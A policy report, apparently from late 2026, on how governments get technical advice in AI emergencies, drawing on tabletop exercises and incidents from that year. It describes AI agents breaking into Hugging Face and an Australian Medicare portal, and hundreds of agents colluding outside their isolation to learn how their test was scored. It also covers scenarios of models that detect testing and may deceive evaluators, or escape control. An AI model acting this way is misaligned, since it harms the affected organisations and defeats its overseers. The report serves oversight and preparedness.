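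Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent then said that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an officer who approves a strike after seeing only an AI system's summary is also "involved", so the principle will do more good if the officer has an adviser who can check the summary.

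VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

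Chan's threshold would produce fewer calls, but the other government may already have started to blame someone by the time a hospital has closed. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but far more false alarms. The technical staff could use Triolo's threshold among themselves and involve political leaders only when Chan's is met.

The recipient must also decide whether to believe the message. A government might truthfully report that an agent has escaped from one of its companies, but an attacker could make the same claim to delay a response. A warning is more credible if it includes details an attacker would want to hide, such as the accounts the agent is using and a way to block it. But those details may also reveal a company's secrets or a weakness in its software. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

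A hotline between governments is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. Technical staff who speak every month about minor incidents might keep answering even when politicians refuse to talk. The dialogue could start with these monthly conversations, even before the governments agree on a threshold.

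### Institutes and scientific panels

Friendly governments can already ask one another for help. The network of national AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, and has run joint tests of models. China is not a member. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If Kenya's government found an AI agent in its tax system, its officials could call AISI and might have a first opinion the next day. AISI would have no duty to answer, and if it held the model under an agreement with the developer, it might need permission to share what it knew.

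Experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, review the published evidence for the *International AI Safety Report* about once a year, with shorter updates in between. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, pointed out that the first version had no way to use classified or proprietary data. A company's logs from the morning of an emergency would be both unpublished and proprietary. An adviser can start with the report's account of what scientists generally know about agents that evade controls, but she can't learn from it what the agent in the emergency is doing.

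The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and publishes an annual report. Its mandate covers only non-military matters, so a commander couldn't expect it to advise on an AI weapon. The panel gives countries without an AI institute a say in the science, and some of them might trust its findings more than those of a British or American body.

Wide participation takes time. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve summaries line by line, and Pouget and colleagues say the full cycle takes five to seven years. They recommended a broad UN process alongside a faster, narrower report by independent scientists, because no single body could be quick, inclusive and technically deep at once. Neither the process nor the report was meant for emergencies. Chatham House considers multilateral forums too slow for the emergency itself but useful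 beforehand for agreeing on common terms and limits.

The speeds below are estimates based on how each body works, since none has published a response time for an AI emergency.

| Source of advice | Likely time to a useful answer | Can it use secret or company evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A government's own AI institute or defence scientists | Hours to days | Yes, if the owner shares it |
| Another country's AI institute | One day to several | Only where sharing agreements allow |
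| US–China incident channel | Hours, once it has staff | Only what the sender chooses to reveal |
| International AI Safety Report | Months | No established route |
| UN scientific panel | Months to a year | No established route |

Individual members of the slow panels may be able to advise sooner than the panels can. A government without specialists could call one of the report's scientists that afternoon and would probably get a thoughtful answer. But the answer would be one person's opinion, without the review that gives the report its authority. The government could get better advice by calling three of these scientists separately and arranging beforehand how to show them the logs.

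## Exercises and scenario studies of AI emergencies

Governments can test their arrangements for technical advice by rehearsing them. The usual method is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a real emergency talk through an invented one.

### How a tabletop exercise works

The organiser first decides what to test, for instance whether a minister can get a technical opinion within two hours. Each player takes a role, often close to their real job. A facilitator describes the opening situation and then releases messages on a timetable. For example, a hospital might report at 09:00 that its appointment system has stopped, and a journalist might ask at 09:40 whether an AI agent is responsible. Some messages are included only to make the exercise harder. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a consultant whose surprises for energy companies include "the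 CIO got stuck in an elevator", which makes the chief information officer unavailable when needed. The players must make a decision by a deadline, and afterwards they discuss what went wrong.

Exercises are often useful because they expose awkward gaps in preparation while little is at stake. When a facilitator asks whom the players would call to read an AI agent's logs, they may name three people, one of whom has retired. Asked who can order the data centre to shut down, two officials may each say that the other can. The players may also find that nobody knows how long the hospitals could manage on paper.

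An exercise without a clear aim may discover nothing. One security researcher told Hurley that such teams end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

### American preparedness in 2024, and since

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, is a scenario study with no players. It covers three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users of a public model get around its safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each one, the paper examines how the US government would notice the emergency, what the government could do and what it lacked.

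In the first scenario, a company uses its newest model to automate AI research, and progress becomes ten times faster. The model can tell when it is being tested. It seems helpful, but the evaluators don't believe they could detect a lie. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

The study made ten recommendations. The government has since acted on several of them, mostly in part.

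| Recommended in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' staff regularly and place inspectors inside companies | Some companies let officials test their models voluntarily; there is no public sign of resident government inspectors |
| Staff a hotline with AI specialists | California has a reporting office and New York's opens in January, but neither is a national hotline |
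| Create an emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies, with no budget and no AI researcher among its four named members |
| Write plans with agreed triggers | The federal cybersecurity agency has a playbook for sharing information; loss of control still has no agreed trigger |
| Hold regular drills | Several agencies have held exercises, though not on a known schedule |
| Set up fast international communication | The United States and China have announced a channel, but hadn't said by mid-November who would staff it |

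The worried employee would have more places to call now than in 2024. At midnight she would probably still have trouble choosing one.

### A robot insurgency, step by step

RAND, an American research organisation, has since run exercises with human players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. An expert briefed the players at the start of each of the two turns and answered their questions.

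The four groups had 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one played entirely by current and former officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

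The players needed a technical judgement at nearly every step. RAND didn't assign these questions to particular people, so the last column lists who would most likely answer them.

| Point in the scenario | Judgement needed | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines fail across the country | Is this one attack, or several faults at once? | The companies that run the machines, and federal cyber specialists |
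| Suspicion falls on China, terrorists or an AI agent | How likely is each, and what evidence would tell them apart? | The NSA and FBI, with engineers from AI companies |
| Players ask whether more attacks are coming | Which weakness did the attacker use, and where else does it exist? | The machines' manufacturers, some of them abroad |
| Players consider switching systems off | Which ones can go off separately, and whom would that hurt? | Water, power and hospital engineers |
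| Officials blame AI agents | Whose model is it, and did someone release it deliberately? | CAISI and the developer |
| The agents don't communicate | What are they trying to achieve, and would they respond to a message? | Researchers who have studied that model, inside and outside the company |
| Players consider a counterattack | Would it stop the agents, or destroy equipment needed for the recovery? | Military cyber specialists and data-centre engineers |

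The second question mattered most to the players. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The president can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a mistake about the attacker could ruin the response.

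In the first turn, the organisers gave the players no evidence about who was responsible for the attack. The players badly wanted to know, but instead of guessing or waiting, they looked for steps that made sense whoever had attacked: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. RAND calls these "no-regret" options, but the term doesn't fit all of them. Isolating a data centre could cut off 60 hospitals, even if it is the right step whoever attacked.

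The players leaned towards more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether another attack was coming. An adviser who couldn't name the attacker could therefore still have helped by finding the weakness the attacker had used and working out how many other machines shared it.

All four groups wanted to switch off only the infected or most vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines those were, so they used the official list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to unplug first. Switching off only those machines is a narrower option than the general shutdown power that British ministers rejected in September 2026, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

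Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications everyone planned to use. For an adviser, whether communications are secure comes before most other questions, because a government that can't trust its telephones can't safely consult the developer. The players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The players had no way to compare the damage from such a weapon with the damage from the agents.

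### When officials know the cause but not the danger

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe ran, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers.

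In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew which model was involved, but they had no threshold agreed in advance for a national crisis. They couldn't agree on whether the attacks amounted to one, and they spent time debating this instead of responding. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks.

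The government in the scenario had publicly funded that developer, and acting against it would mean admitting a mistake. An adviser would have to tell ministers that evidence from a company they had championed might be biased, and the ministers might not want to hear it.

In the second turn, a rival released a model that anyone could download, with similar abilities and few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would no longer solve the problem, so the officials had to think about defence instead. They found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. They preferred giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk over issuing a broad public warning. A water company, for example, might be told which program to update that night.

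Researchers have started to suggest thresholds. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control into degrees and ties them to thresholds for national-level harm in the United States. It also concentrates on what people can change outside the model: where it runs, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An engineer can cancel an agent's passwords in minutes without understanding its motives, which RAND's players would have struggled to work out.

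Governments don't always learn the cause of an emergency in time to use that information. In seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, held between June 2025 and April 2026, China stirred up anger over AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage overlapped, and players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. State and local officials could face the attack first, without clear channels to federal agencies.

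The same series includes a scenario in which an American company claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at every intellectual task, just as China announces a $200 billion programme to build it within a year. Girven, who wrote RAND's account of the series, reports that players in six runs needed a credible way to verify technical claims. Even though nobody had been attacked, the president would have needed someone outside the company to tell him whether its claim was true.

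The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which participants received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* covers an exercise for members and staff of two US House of Representatives committees. They dealt with suspected Chinese attacks on ports, railways and airports during a crisis over Taiwan, and had to decide which networks to defend first and judge how far their response might escalate the conflict.

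### Companies in the room

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads American civilian cyber defence, held its first AI exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from governments and companies took part in the four-hour exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services could have answered questions that no official could. CISA kept the simulated incident secret, as is normal, so outsiders can't judge how difficult it was.

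After a second exercise, CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. It covers how companies can report an incident, what protections apply to the information, and what CISA does when it receives a report. Reporting is voluntary, and the playbook concerns cybersecurity, so an engineer who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, but has no break-in to report, may not be sure that it applies.

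In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise. The Army's release, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (EIN Presswire), describes a future crisis in which an enemy uses AI to attack Army networks faster than people can respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could help its defenders. Several of their companies sell such tools, so the exercise was not a neutral test of whether the Army needs them. However, the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider, none of which was a specific product.

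AI companies also rehearse on their own. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through possible emergencies, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The industry's planning reportedly focuses on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws after a catastrophe. That is sensible preparation for the political aftermath, but it doesn't establish whom a minister would call at the company when an emergency begins. If governments and companies rehearse separately, each can assume that the other has planned for whatever it left out.

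### Britain's five scenarios

The British government published a set of longer-term scenarios in July 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Government Office for Science worked with AISI and other experts to describe five possible versions of 2030. In the mildest, "slow burn", laws and safety concerns limit what AI systems may do by themselves. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, controls critical systems and has hidden goals. The other three vary in who leads the technology, how many jobs it displaces and how well countries cooperate on safety. McLean, the chief scientific adviser, stressed that the scenarios are not predictions.

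Departments should test their plans against each scenario and identify what they would need to measure to tell which one was approaching. Those measurements could become triggers for convening advisers.

None of the scenarios includes a deadline for a minister's decision, but an exercise organiser could add one and set the same emergency in two of them. In the "slow burn" scenario, shutting down a misbehaving AI system might cause little disruption, because people still do most of the important work. In the extreme scenario, a shutdown might also bring down the power grid, and the advisers' own AI tools might share the system's hidden goals. Advisers who had practised only in the "slow burn" scenario could badly underestimate the damage a shutdown would do in the extreme one.

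Officials can rehearse the plan for AI agent incidents, which Narayan promised in October, before they finish it. A two-page draft would be enough to find out whether AISI, NCSC and the Cabinet Office each expect one of the others to take the lead.

### Problems with the method

Four runs are a small sample. Even if only half of all such groups would raise a particular concern, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four would raise it. The groups also heard much the same briefing, which may explain some of their agreement. RAND has since combined observations from 26 games across five other scenarios in its *Infinite Potential* series. The larger sample helps, although RAND designed all the games.

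The players weren't typical either. RAND invited people from offices that deal with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own specialists recommended. A real cabinet includes ministers who have never thought about AI, so a real meeting might go more slowly. People who accept an invitation to a game about rogue AI may also take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do.

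Designers also decide what is true in the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, the threat is always real, and after a week somebody finds out who is responsible. In a real emergency, the evidence might never show who was responsible, or the "attack" might turn out to be a faulty update. Officials who play several games that end with a rogue agent could become too quick to suspect one. A good series of exercises would include some false alarms, without telling the players which they were.

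In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) make a similar criticism of war games in which AI models play the leaders. These games usually have few runs, with uncontrolled differences between them, and outcomes changed when designers gave the models different objectives. Human players might be less sensitive to their instructions, but RAND's designers also changed their scenario and its options between runs.

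Players may be wrong about what would have helped them. Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted faster attribution, but they might have argued just as long with a good estimate. RAND has suggested giving future players that capability and watching what changes. It would learn more if it chose at random which groups received the capability.

Random assignment is practical in crisis games. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran as a randomised trial in 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival's military use of AI and found no observable effect on their strategy. Researchers could test the wording of emergency advice in the same way, by giving half the groups the phrase "a realistic possibility" and the other half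 a percentage with a sentence about the quality of the evidence.

### Whether rehearsal helps

Supporters of exercises reply that an exercise can be useful without predicting anything. People who have practised a plan should carry it out faster, and even a little time saved can matter. If the number of affected companies doubles every six hours, a two-hour delay increases that number by 26%. A team that already knows whom to call could easily save two hours.

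There is little direct evidence from AI emergencies. The Department for Work and Pensions had a rehearsed plan to use when attackers struck in November 2026, but a single case can't show how the department would have coped without the plan. In one exercise, Ukrainian officials played the attackers and spread AI-generated messages accusing a fictional government of incompetence. Experts commenting on the exercise, cited by natoaktual.cz (a Czech news site summarising the Financial Times), offered informed opinion rather than measurements. They said that simulations improve cooperation between civil institutions and the armed forces but can't fully reproduce war.

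Past emergencies offer better evidence of whether exercises help, but that evidence is mixed. Boston's hospitals had practised for mass casualties before two bombs exploded at the city's marathon in 2013, and every injured person who reached a hospital survived. Practice probably helped, although medical staff were also at the finish line and several major hospitals were nearby.

In October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Britain's Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had finished acting on fewer than half of the exercise's 22 lessons. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody practised deciding whether to try to stop the virus at the start.

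Boston's doctors had practised almost exactly the tasks they later performed, whereas ministers in 2020 had to make a decision that Cygnus had not covered. Rehearsal therefore seems more likely to help with the predictable parts of an AI emergency, such as reaching the right engineer, preserving the logs and confirming who can give an order. It may help less with judging what an unfamiliar agent is doing.

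The predictable parts are also easy to measure. An official could phone AISI's duty adviser without warning at three in the morning and time how long a first written opinion took to reach the minister's office. If it took five hours in January and 90 minutes in June, the government would know that at least this part of its response had improved.

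## How technical findings reached governments in the incidents of 2026

Officials can time advice directly in a drill, but for real events outsiders have only the dates that governments and companies release. These often show when a finding became public rather than when a minister heard it. Six cases from 2026 have enough published dates to reconstruct at least part of the sequence from event to decision.

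### Claude Mythos Preview, April

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it held back from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI tested the model and released its findings six days after the announcement, according to the Indian Express. No other government body outside the United States had access. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but they could not check Anthropic's account, so their governments had to rely on it until AISI published.

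AISI found that Mythos did better when it had more computing power, which suggested that further gains were likely. It also stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions and had given the model explicit instructions and access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That caveat matters to a minister because the tests showed what the model could do with that help, but not whether it could have gained access on its own or would have tried.

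On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They explained that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do work that once needed rare expertise. They wanted company boards to take responsibility for security. According to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the government's announcement of the letter cited AISI's analysis of Mythos. The head of the NCSC published his own letter in the Financial Times at about the same time.

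Within two weeks of the announcement, a technical finding had reached ministers and they had acted on it. The route was short because AISI then belonged to Kendall's department, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister. The decision was also easy, because companies benefit from repairing old weaknesses whether or not Mythos is as dangerous as it seemed. If ministers had been deciding whether to restrict the model, they would have needed much more from AISI, such as an estimate of how soon other companies would have a similar one.

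Six days is too long for many emergencies, but AISI can produce a first result sooner. The Indian Express reported that AISI's specialists took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. That was a narrower task than assessing everything Mythos could do, but a minister with a deadline that evening would probably prefer the six-hour result, clearly marked as unreviewed, to a polished evaluation the following week.

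### OpenAI's agents in Australia and at Hugging Face

The longest delay of the year was in Australia. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

The delay between an incident and a company's report of it includes the time the company takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to report it. If the company notices on day 80 and reports on day 84, a rule requiring a report within 24 hours of noticing would save only three days, and better monitoring would help far more. If it notices on day 4 and still reports on day 84, the same rule would save 79 days. A parliamentary committee deciding which remedy to demand should therefore ask when anyone at the company first saw evidence of the incident.

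Late notice also weakens the advice a government can get. Australia has its own AI institute, but specialists who start work twelve weeks after an event depend on the logs that survive. If a portal deleted its detailed logs after 60 days, those from 18 June would have been gone by 10 September.

Events moved faster at Hugging Face, partly because the victim noticed the attack and announced it. Several of the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage.

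| Date | Event | What a government could learn from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | An autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this | Whose models had carried out the attack |
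| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and what they probably wanted |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored. METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

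An official who heard about the attack on 16 July could reasonably have suspected criminals or a foreign state. OpenAI took another four days to conclude that the agents were its own. The victim had evidence of the damage, but OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker. Governments could shorten this stage. On the day a victim reports an attack by an unknown agent, AISI or its American counterpart could send the times and network addresses to each of the leading AI companies and ask them to check their own systems. Most would find nothing, but the check might take an engineer an hour, and in this case OpenAI could have started containing its agents days earlier.

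The later findings, from METR and Redwood, took longer and were published 44 days after the attack ended, too late to help contain it. But they change what an adviser should expect in future incidents. If hundreds of supposedly separate agents can organise themselves, an engineer who finds one agent misbehaving should check the others before telling a minister that the problem is under control.

The public record contains much less about what British ministers made of this. On 4 September, 45 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the committee's chair asked in a letter published by the UK Parliament what assessment the government had made of the attack's implications for AI safety in Britain. She also asked what ministers had discussed with AI companies about systems that bypass safety controls, and how confident ministers were in the companies' testing. Her questions suggest that Parliament had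 seen no such assessment. Ministers might still have had one, since AISI could have briefed them privately in July. On 12 October, almost twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Narayan promised a specialist capability for such incidents.

### The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister

On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham about the risk that AI would advance beyond human control. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) probably recorded advice Burnham had already heard, since 10 Downing Street referred to his conversations with the institute over the preceding days. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs on Monday, and the government published all four pages at 15:24 that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026).

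According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, the directors began their argument with how much AI companies now use AI to build their next models. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday's worth at the start of the year. AISI concluded that this could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027.

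Progress could become hard to control even if people stay involved. If AI systems write more code than people can read, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and any mistake those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Governments may also learn about the problem late, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some. Signs that AI was improving itself without people might become available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico.

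The directors also described the weaknesses in their evidence. They didn't know when progress would accelerate or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data might slow it, and so might AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic's 26% relied on ratings made by its own models. The OpenAI figure measures how long agents work, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful.

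Burnham read out the sentence containing the conclusion, and The Straits Times printed it in full. That sentence is less useful as emergency advice than the argument supporting it.

| Element | AISI's wording | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI capabilities advance faster than "the ability to oversee and control them" | A way to tell when this has happened |
| Condition | "on the current course" | Which changes would count as a different course |
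| Date | None | A deadline; the 2027 date applies to faster progress, not to this event |
| Probability | "could" | A number or a range |
| Confidence | "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" | Whether the doubt concerns the event or the evidence |

Taken literally, the sentence is odd, because "could" covers any chance above zero, and few scientists would be highly uncertain about whether something is merely *possible*. The caveats elsewhere in the letter suggest that the directors thought the danger was substantial and the evidence for it was weak, but a reader who saw only this sentence couldn't tell.

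The missing number mattered little for what Burnham did next. International talks and a new Cabinet committee cost very little compared with the possible harm, so he might well have chosen them at 10% or at 60%. If he had been deciding whether to ask a company to stop training a model, he would have needed to know which of those figures was closer. A version for that decision, with invented figures, might read:

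There is about a 40% chance that, by 31 December 2027, at least one leading company will be building its next model mainly from code that no person has checked. We have low confidence in this figure because most of our data come from the companies. If the share of research led by AI stops rising for six months, we would lower the estimate to about 15%.

That describes a narrower event than AISI's sentence does, and some would object that it leaves out what people most fear. It could be one of several. But Burnham could check in 2028 whether it had happened, and could find out in the meantime whether it was becoming more likely.

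Burnham read out the directors' doubts along with their conclusion, unlike the American health secretary in 1976 and the Italian official in L'Aquila, who did not pass on their experts' doubts. His own remarks went further than the directors had. He said in the Downing Street statement that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", but told MPs that "we're at the tipping point", though he added that it wasn't "all doom".

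News outlets weakened or left out the uncertainty in the advice when they repeated it. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", which could describe someone who was 95% sure. ITPro paraphrased the sentence without any doubt. Eastern Eye's *'We're at the tipping point'* quoted it accurately from "AI capabilities" onwards but left out the earlier half, which contained the doubt. Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI* said that Burnham's own advisers were forecasting that the technology was close to slipping out of human control, a much more alarming forecast than the one in the letter.

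Reporters also disagreed about who had judged that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed the phrase to AISI's letter, and WSOC-TV to Burnham. A reader might trust it more as a finding by scientists than as the opinion of a politician who was asking for an international agreement.

Publishing the letter on the same day limited the damage, since anyone who doubted a headline could check the original. AISI could also have reduced it by stating the uncertainty within the claim, as in "There is a 40% chance that...", because a separate clause in front of the claim is easier to leave out of a quotation.

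The letter's effect is less clear. Officials can hardly have designed a Cabinet committee and a plan for Britain's G20 presidency between Sunday and Monday afternoon, so the letter probably supported decisions that Burnham had already made or was close to making. That is a legitimate use of scientific advice, but it makes the one-day gap between letter and announcement a poor measure of how quickly a government can respond to an unexpected warning.

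### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The same Monday, Burnham told MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. The department had detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November. On Friday, a spokesperson for Burnham had not ruled out "malicious" activity, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattack on UK pensions system ‘enabled using AI,’ says Burnham*. The Korea Times reported that his office had by then seen no evidence that anyone had targeted other departments. The department confirmed a deliberate attack on Saturday.

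Ministers therefore took four days to go from describing the incident as unexplained to describing it as enabled by AI. Their certainty varied even on that Monday. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools, but was "confirming" it by the end of his answer. Downing Street used the weaker word "suggested". Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons "we believe that this was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools", according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*. His department's public notice, last updated on the Sunday, did not mention AI.

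The only evidence ministers offered was the speed and nature of the attack. Speed is a reasonable clue to AI involvement, because the NCSC had noticed that recent AI-assisted attacks were faster and more persistent than others. But ordinary hacking software is fast too. Suppose half of all attacks on large organisations now involve AI tools, and investigators would see such speed in 90% of those attacks and 40% of the rest. The speed would then raise the probability of AI involvement from 50% to 69%. On the British yardstick that is "likely", which fits Burnham's first wording much better than his second.

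Investigators may have had stronger evidence that they couldn't reveal. McFadden declined to promise full disclosure of the attack's scope and origin because details could help future attackers. That is a fair reason for withholding the technical evidence, but it doesn't explain why the government also withheld the name of the agency that made the assessment and how confident it was. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from either. By the evening of 1 December ministers had neither published technical evidence nor withdrawn the claim.

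"Enabled by AI" can mean that a criminal asked a chatbot to tidy up some code, or that an agent planned and carried out most of the attack. Martin pointed out that Burnham had not explained whether AI had helped human hackers or done the work itself. The answer would matter for the investigation because, if the attackers had used a commercial model, the company that runs it might have records of their account. In that case, asking which model they used would be more useful than asking whether AI was involved.

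Ministers' statements about personal data changed in a similar way. The department had found no evidence that anyone had lost data, but was still investigating whether the attackers had seen or removed any. Burnham's statement to MPs was close to that finding: he said there was no evidence "at this point" of theft. In Yeni Şafak's report, he had stressed that personal data was protected. Four days into an investigation, a lack of evidence partly reflects how much the investigators have had time to search. An adviser could make that clear by saying how much they had examined, for example six of the ten affected systems.

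Burnham also told MPs that AI had assisted more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may well be real, as IBTimes UK reported that NCSC had seen a marked increase since September. But organisations that have just read a warning about AI-assisted attacks are more likely to identify one, correctly or not. If they judge mainly by speed, the count will include some ordinary attacks. NCSC could test this by applying the November criteria to a sample of attacks from the spring.

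Canada made a similar claim on the same day. Its foreign ministry had detected unauthorised activity on 25 November and taken its export permit system offline until the 28th. According to KBY Technologies, the Canadian government said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, but did not name any tool. The wording was more cautious than McFadden's, although Canada published no technical evidence either. The two governments' claims confirm each other only if each government examined its own evidence.

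Most of the British decisions would have made sense without AI. The department moved 1,400 staff to answer telephones while its online services were down, and ministers ordered reviews of the attack, the department's systems and cyber defences across government. The claim about AI contributed more to Burnham's wider argument than to these decisions, because he presented it to MPs in the same session as AISI's warning. The claim and the warning had little technical connection, since AISI was concerned with AI that escapes human control, whereas the attackers, as far as anyone had said, were people using AI as a tool.

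### American statements on encryption, December

Two days later, on 2 December, the American government warned of an AI danger that had not yet harmed anyone. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In a joint statement published by the NSA, they assessed that recent advances in AI did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

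The same day, the NSA sent a separate advisory to the people who run classified and military networks. According to DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement*, the advisory described the discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The NSA urged the operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the accompanying guidance included instructions to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that many websites rely on.

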